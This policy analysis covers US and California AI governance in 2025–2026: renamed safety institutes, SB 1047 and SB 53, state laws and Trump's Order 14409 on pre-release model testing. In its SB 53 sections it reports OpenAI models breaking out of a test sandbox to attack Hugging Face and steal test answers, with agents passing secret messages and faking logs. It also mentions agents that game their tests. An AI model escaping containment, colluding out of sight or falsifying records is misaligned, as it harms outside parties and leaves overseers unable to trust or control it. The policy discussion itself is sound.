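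Both sides may be right, because they are concerned with different audiences. If testers discover that a model can do something dangerous, it helps if they can reach people who can act quickly. Outsiders, however, need a reason to believe a reassuring result, and they have less reason to believe it the closer the testers are to politicians who want the industry to succeed. Publishing the tests would help, since other researchers could check the methods. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public.

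The center also lost two directors in 2026. The first left in April, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Whatever its name, an office without stable leadership has little power to resist instructions from the White House.

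### The work under three names

Sorting the American office's published work by the danger it addresses gives a better test of the change than any mission statement.

| Name at the time | Work | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Draft guideline on misuse, 2024 | People who use models to do harm |
| CAISI | Draft on automated benchmark tests, early 2026 | Whether test results are valid |
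| CAISI | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | A Chinese model's abilities |
| CAISI | Blog post on cheating in tests of AI agents | Agents that game their tests |
| CAISI | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 | A Chinese model |
| CAISSI | Incident practices, October 2026 | Agents that exceed their operators' limits |
| CAISSI | Draft on measuring "uplift", November 2026 | How much AI adds to what people can do |

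The list does not show a steady shift in focus from accidents to hostile actors. The guideline issued under the "safety" name was about hostile people, while the guidance that deals most directly with uncontrolled agents appeared under a name that mentions neither safety nor security. Interest in such agents also predates the summer's incidents. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop for more than 400 participants on incidents that included "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the workshop to a federal directive, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

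Much of the CAISI-era work fits neither category. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on how to make tests valid and reproducible, which is useful whatever the test is for. Other papers covered the statistics of evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to its 2026 news listings, NIST also worked with the British institute and agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. A consortium organised through NIST was to focus on "AI innovation and adoption".

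In November, NIST (2026) also issued a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft came from NIST's cybersecurity programme, so CAISI is not the only part of NIST that deals with AI security.

The sharpest change was in public reporting on American models. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. The center still published some research, so the Associated Press's description of it as having stopped is too broad. The incident practices had appeared three weeks before that description, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed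 on 24 November, with comments open until February. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the reported instruction.

The center therefore still told developers how to test and the public about at least one Chinese model, but it no longer published the results that would be most useful to American buyers. Security is a reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how a model can help hackers may itself help them. But it does not justify withholding everything, since testers could publish a short verdict or their findings on reliability and leave out the dangerous details.

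The office's testing access expanded. It had voluntary agreements with two developers as the US AI Safety Institute and announced three more as CAISI. But Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the allocation had not grown by late 2026. The Associated Press also reported that staff had left. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

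Britain's much better funded institute did not suffer the same squeeze after its change of name.

### Other countries and the international network

The network that connects these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By early 2026 it was publishing as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, the name NIST used when it announced the network's list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Members can work on "measurement" without agreeing on what the danger is, or whether there is one, which is convenient for a group that includes both the United States and the European Union.

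Some countries kept the word "safety". Japan, Canada and South Korea had founded AI safety institutes in 2024 and did not drop the word in 2025. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after both the British and the American changes. France had set up a body for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI a few days before the Paris summit, and because the French word can mean either safety or security, French officials never had to choose. The retreat from "safety" was strongest in the British and American governments, which had done the most to spread the word, and in the joint name they shared with the other countries.

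### Shelter or restriction

Supporters of the new names can reasonably argue that the names protected the work. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, an office named for the previous government's priority was an obvious next target. The office stayed in NIST under a name the administration had chosen, signed up more developers and published guidance on agents that escape control. Its staff could present that guidance as an extension of cybersecurity, which few politicians oppose.

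It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the name change. The guidance on agents came after several developers had admitted that their models broke into outside systems, and public anxiety might have led to it whatever the institute was called. No one can know whether the administration would have denied adequate funding to an American AI Safety Institute that kept its name, but the renamed office has not been well funded either.

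The opposing view, that the new names narrowed the institutes' work, is strongest on fairness. The British government explicitly took bias off its institute's agenda, and none of CAISI's six tasks would lead it to study discrimination. The case is weaker on misalignment, because the British institute expanded its support for alignment research and CAISI wrote about agents that cheat or exceed their limits. However, CAISI has no stated duty to continue this work, and its director, who is currently temporary, could drop the subject without departing from the task list.

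Britain adopted the more explicit security label but ended up with stronger safety research than the United States, so the name alone cannot explain the weakness of the American office. Funding, stable leadership and scientists' freedom to choose their own questions explain more. The label may matter most for secrecy, because an office that exists to defeat enemies can always justify withholding a warning by saying it would help those enemies, while one that exists to prevent accidents is expected to warn the people who might be hurt.

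## "Transparency" as light regulation in California's SB 53

California's legislators shifted their emphasis from "safety" to "transparency", while federal officials shifted theirs to "security". On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and made them liable for failures. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow those plans and report serious incidents.

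### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the range of models covered. From 2026, according to the California Legislature's digest, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

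The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the vetoed bill would also have required developers to be able to switch off models under their direct control and to submit safety plans to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company can satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing an accurate document, but liability depends on what its model does, which is much harder to predict and budget for.

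Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would impose costs to prevent a danger that was not real. Eight Californian members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported two years later. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, supported the aim of AI safety but said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's position as a global hub at risk. The $100 million threshold would have spared small developers the direct costs, but start-ups that build products on large models might still have suffered if liability had slowed the release of those models.

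In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he thought the bill was badly targeted. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

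Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. He could reply that a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, which would mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about their scope.

Newsom's point about uses makes more sense for discrimination or privacy than for catastrophic risks. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. On the question of evidence, he pointed to forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute within nine months.

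### The working group's reasoning

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should approach frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group used case studies from other fields to propose principles for "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety and innovation.

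The group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise needed to judge the risks. The report therefore argues that the government should let companies design their own precautions, require them to disclose the evidence supporting those precautions, and give public bodies the means to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws.

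British ministers had put off legislating until they knew more about AI, but the Californian group proposed using legislation to gather that information. This works only if the state can verify what it receives, and the "verify" in "trust but verify" is much harder to put into law than the "trust".

The group said little about who should pay when a model does harm. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic complained that the group's report did not seriously consider liability and would probably delay any bill on the subject until at least 2026, because it came out more than halfway through the legislative year. SB 53 does not include liability, which had been among the strongest parts of SB 1047.

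On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" built on the group's recommendations.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is officially named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

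Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

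The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. Legislators did not set a minimum standard for any of these, but a company must follow the framework it publishes, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

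When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller companies need only list basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

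All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
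- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If one of them sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates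 to anyone who uses it.

Employees outside the risk team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but they have much weaker protection if they discover a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under this part of the law if it fails to.

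To support innovation, SB 53 also calls for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers. The state must send the plan to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute provision takes effect only if legislators fund it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in training costs | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
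| Main duty | Adopt safety protocols before training | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No such duty |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Consequences | Liability for harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

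### From a release to an incident

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and releases it on 1 March. The company must already have a framework on its website, and by release it must also publish a transparency report. This report may be part of the longer technical document that developers usually issue with a new model. Through the spring, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any internal risk assessments.

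In a hypothetical case, a company's staff discover on 1 June that an agent running on its model has escaped their control, entered a hospital's network and disabled equipment, injuring a patient. This counts as a critical safety incident because a loss of control has caused an injury. If other patients are still in danger, the company has until 2 June to alert an authority that can respond. By 16 June, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a report with the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

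The company doesn't have to withdraw the model or tell the public. The patient can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 creates no new right to compensation. The attorney general can seek a penalty if he finds that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The state keeps individual reports confidential but must produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027, so the public may eventually see the incident as part of a total.

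If hospital staff had restored the equipment before anyone was hurt, the company would probably not have had to report the incident. It would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that met every condition of the fourth category, or if the incident had caused catastrophic harm.

### Light-touch law or safety law

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety. It also listed the amendments that had made the bill lighter since the committee first approved it 10–0. Legislators had dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030. They had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They had also taken risk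 assessments of internal models out of public view and narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that actually cause harm.

The committee said these changes were meant to answer opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, still opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, treated the same concessions as evidence that the industry had lobbied successfully to weaken the bill.

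Anthropic supported the bill, which did roughly what Dario Amodei had asked of governments after the Paris summit. Supporting it also meant relatively little change for a large developer. According to the legislature's findings, the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The law would make rivals meet the same standard.

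Wiener described the bill in terms of both transparency and safety. In July he stressed transparency, but in September he told the committee that the bill would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". When Newsom signed it, Wiener spoke of supporting innovation while adding "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk".

Newsom's announcement of SB 53 combined many of the reassuring phrases then in use. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from Biden's revoked executive order. In it, Newsom called SB 53 the country's first "frontier AI safety legislation" and said it would build public trust while the industry continued to thrive. Under "Innovation", his office listed only CalCompute, which did not yet have funding.

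"Transparency" described most of SB 53 more accurately than "safety legislation" did. A voter who heard the latter might reasonably have assumed that someone had to check a model before its release, which the law does not require. However, the law goes beyond transparency by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which regulates what they do as well as what they disclose.

### The incident that nobody had to report

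SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) set up a secure portal for incident reports and internal risk summaries, which it describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Because these filings are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027, outsiders have had little way to know how much companies submit.

An early dispute concerned SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks. In February, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reported an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without taking the steps its framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the law, complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting a breach.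 The source is weak, but Calvin's complaint points to a real difficulty, which is that companies write the frameworks they must follow and may benefit from wording them vaguely.

A much bigger test came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' statements. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and attacked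 Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

The models "were told to hack," according to the public broadcaster KQED, but nobody had told them to break into another company. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

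Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this might happen. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so only the one about deception could apply. They thought OpenAI's models had arguably deceived their developer, but public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The behavior also had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. That condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It was hardest to show that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

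Some of the missing evidence appeared after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. These findings considerably strengthen the argument that deception occurred, though OpenAI could still dispute the link to catastrophic risk.

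That sequence exposes a flaw in the law's design. A developer must decide whether an incident shows deception and greater catastrophic risk before it has to report anything, yet reports are meant to help the state find that out. The reports SB 53 does require can also be very brief. Arnold and Llerena recommended requiring basic reports for a wider range of events, with fuller details later, and giving the state power to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower rule, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair objection to a rule covering every breach, but not to one covering models that escape their developers and attack outsiders.

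OpenAI also decided how much the researchers could see. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Under the vetoed SB 1047, outside scrutiny would not have depended on OpenAI's permission, and the attorney general could have read an auditor's full report. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the incident, and Calvin said mandatory audits could have helped prevent it. Neither claim is certain, because an annual audit can easily miss a flaw in one test environment.

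Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He can bring a case under SB 53 without a breach of the reporting rule, because frameworks must cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and a company that broke its promises could face a penalty.

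### California returns to mandatory safety rules

In August OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Fortune (2026) reported criticism that tougher rules might protect OpenAI from competitors, much as Vance had warned in Paris. However, rules limited to companies with revenue above $500 million would not burden a start-up.

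In September Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could help build the auditing profession that "verify" requires.

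The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to each company, and independent assessors would test models throughout training, development and use. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

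These proposals would go beyond SB 1047 in some respects and replace much of the trust in "trust but verify" with direct requirements. Newsom complained that leaving regulation to the companies allowed "the fox to guard the henhouse", which is close to what critics had said about SB 53. His office still presented safety as compatible with innovation, and Nick Maduros, the state's government operations secretary, called them "two sides of the same coin". The governor's office had used similar language in 2025 for SB 53, which required little of companies, and was now applying it to mandatory testing and shutdown orders.

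The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to put what they called "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The bill's supporters are openly asking companies to slow down, a very different argument from the one Newsom and Wiener made for SB 53.

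### New York and Illinois

Newsom hoped other states would follow California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement called the law a blueprint and stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was already in progress when he signed. By the summer of 2026, New York had enacted it and Illinois had enacted a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept legislating despite the Trump administration's opposition to burdensome regulation.

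*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their main elements. Arnold and Llerena found that the three states also define "critical safety incident" identically, and described the reporting requirements in all existing state AI laws as light-touch.

Matching laws reduce developers' cost of complying in several states, which weakens the complaint that state rules form an unmanageable patchwork. But the laws also share a gap in which incidents must be reported. If the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable in California, it was probably not reportable under the other two definitions either.

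Arnold and Llerena criticised the limits some states place on sharing companies' assessments of internal models, since federal agencies may be best able to act on those assessments. SB 53 expressly lets California officials send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the same clause does not mention internal risk summaries.

In early September Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, a state representative from Illinois, asked leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents "a warning shot to us all". The lawmakers came from the three states with transparency statutes, and their request for a new voluntary pact suggests that they did not think those statutes were enough.

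### Disclosure and enforceable promises

The obvious objection to SB 53 is that publishing a safety plan does not make a model safer. A company can comply with the law by accurately describing weak safeguards and following them. SB 53 also gives the state no power to stop a model's release, even if the disclosed test results are alarming.

The law's defenders reply that it turns voluntary commitments, like those of July 2023, into legal duties. A large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks a promise in its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. AEI's report adds that this approach suits a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". If developers find a better way to test models, they can change their frameworks without waiting for a new statute.

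This reply holds for existing promises, but the law may also affect future ones. A company that risks a fine for breaking a specific commitment has a reason to write a vaguer one. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies, warned that many frontier developers were quietly abandoning safety commitments, KQED reported. SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to abandon commitments quietly, and embarrassment may deter some of them, but the law doesn't forbid it.

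The duty to submit internal risk assessments creates a similar incentive. The state receives summaries of "any assessment" a company carries out, so a company that assesses less has less to send. The company's framework limits this, because it must explain how the company assesses internal risks, and the company must follow it. But the company still largely decides how many assessments to do and how thorough they are. Minimum standards set by the state would fix this more directly than larger fines.

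Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, and call it "a critical first step". They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents. By that standard, the law's first year was disappointing. Almost everything the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face came from Hugging Face itself, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and from researchers working within limits that OpenAI had set. The state's first annual summary of incidents may reveal more, but the current definition of an incident could exclude the most important one of the year.

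## "Innovation and security" in voluntary federal testing of AI models

In June 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, issued an order on "innovation and security" that asked developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models before release. Developers were free to refuse, but the request was more intrusive than California's requirement that large AI developers publish safety plans and report certain incidents.

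### From the Action Plan to Mythos

The Trump administration had never abandoned testing. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July as "Winning the Race", attacked red tape but recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, work with developers to examine frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Officials reasoned that because American companies were ahead, the dangers in their models would show what rivals would soon possess. The plan did not require developers to take part in testing, and the policy archive AGORA classes it as applying mainly to the government.

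By that reasoning, an official who opposed AI regulation could support testing American models, because the tests would gather intelligence about future threats. By early May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers.

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, made the matter more urgent that spring. Lewis Brisbois (2026), a law firm, attributes "a notable departure" by an administration that had resisted such measures to the emergence of new frontier models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called models like Mythos a "national security wake-up call", according to California Insider. Neither the firm nor Steinhauser witnessed what persuaded Trump, and his order doesn't mention any specific model. But the order classifies models only by their cyber capabilities, as one would expect if Mythos had prompted it.

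### The cancelled signing

Before officials had finished a draft, some of them publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. The comparison was misleading because the May draft and the final order both explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

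The White House invited technology executives to an Oval Office signing on 21 May, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, campaigned against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" and warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice. According to PBS, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

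A disclaimer does not resolve the problem Sacks warned about. If most leading developers submit their models, government buyers may come to expect a review, and insurers and large customers may follow. A company that declines would then have to explain why and could lose business, even though no licence is required. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, raised the same possibility about the final order, writing that its review periods and other machinery "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". However, the argument applies to almost any successful voluntary standard, including those the technology industry prefers to regulation.

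Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved the text on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

The main change cut early access from 90 days to 30. Industry insiders had wanted about two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The Washington Times (2026) found one new element, a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists. Trump had therefore shortened the review without changing the structure that Sacks objected to. This addressed the complaint about delay, which is easier to negotiate than the fear of licensing.

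### How Order 14409 works

Trump opened the order by defending deregulation. He wrote that America leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and took credit for removing constraints that Biden had placed on developers. He acknowledged only in the second paragraph that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and the word "safety" does not appear in the order.

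Biden had argued that safeguards make innovation possible. Trump mostly reversed this argument, presenting innovation as a source of security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described advancing American AI as a way to strengthen the country's cybersecurity.

The testing scheme in section 3 puts this idea into practice, in five steps:

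1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass it and are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
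5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period in the order ends with release to the trusted partners, although it is described in some accounts as ending with public release. Trump set no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait longer than a month.

The partners are meant to give defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to a criminal and the hospital the criminal would attack. If the hospital's suppliers get the model first, they can repair the flaws before anyone else finds them. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

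This is a better argument for compatibility than the general claim that security helps innovation, because it is specific about who benefits from a staged release and how. The argument depends on defenders fixing flaws about as quickly as a model finds them, so a small utility with one technician may gain little from 30 days' notice of a thousand weaknesses.

Funding was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

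Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 of the order as the legal basis for a licence, but Congress could still create one, and agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review dragged on for 60 days.

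In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The wording fits a hacker who directs an agent at a bank better than it fits an agent that leaves a company's test environment and attacks someone on its own, as OpenAI's models did the following month.

### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

| | Biden's Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Order 14409 (2026) |
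|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, as an interim threshold | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| How a developer finds out | It can calculate the answer | It can ask the government |
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
| Access to the model itself | Not required | Invited, for up to 30 days |
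| Risks in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyber operations |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | No provision |
| Foreign customers of cloud providers | Commerce Department to propose reporting rules | No provision |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Permission before release | Not required | Not required |

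The June order (Order 14409) is closer to an expansion of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntarily in 2024 than to a restoration of Biden's reporting rule. Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to hand them over for government review. Government testing before release came from the 2024 agreements, which survived the change of president. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, was therefore not quite right to describe the June order as "a full circle" and a revival of the safety review Trump had abolished.

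Biden also required developers to report on their own tests, while Trump asked them to give officials access to their models. Trump's request went further in this respect, because a company's report can mislead if its tests were poor, and officials with access can run better ones. But Biden's rule covered every developer above the threshold, including any with something to hide, who would be the least likely to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

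Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. The 2026 threshold should be better at including small models that hack well and excluding large ones that do not. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

### An export ban ten days later

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The government did not need Order 14409 to do this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the department used export controls, which restrict, on national security grounds, what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure that it complied.

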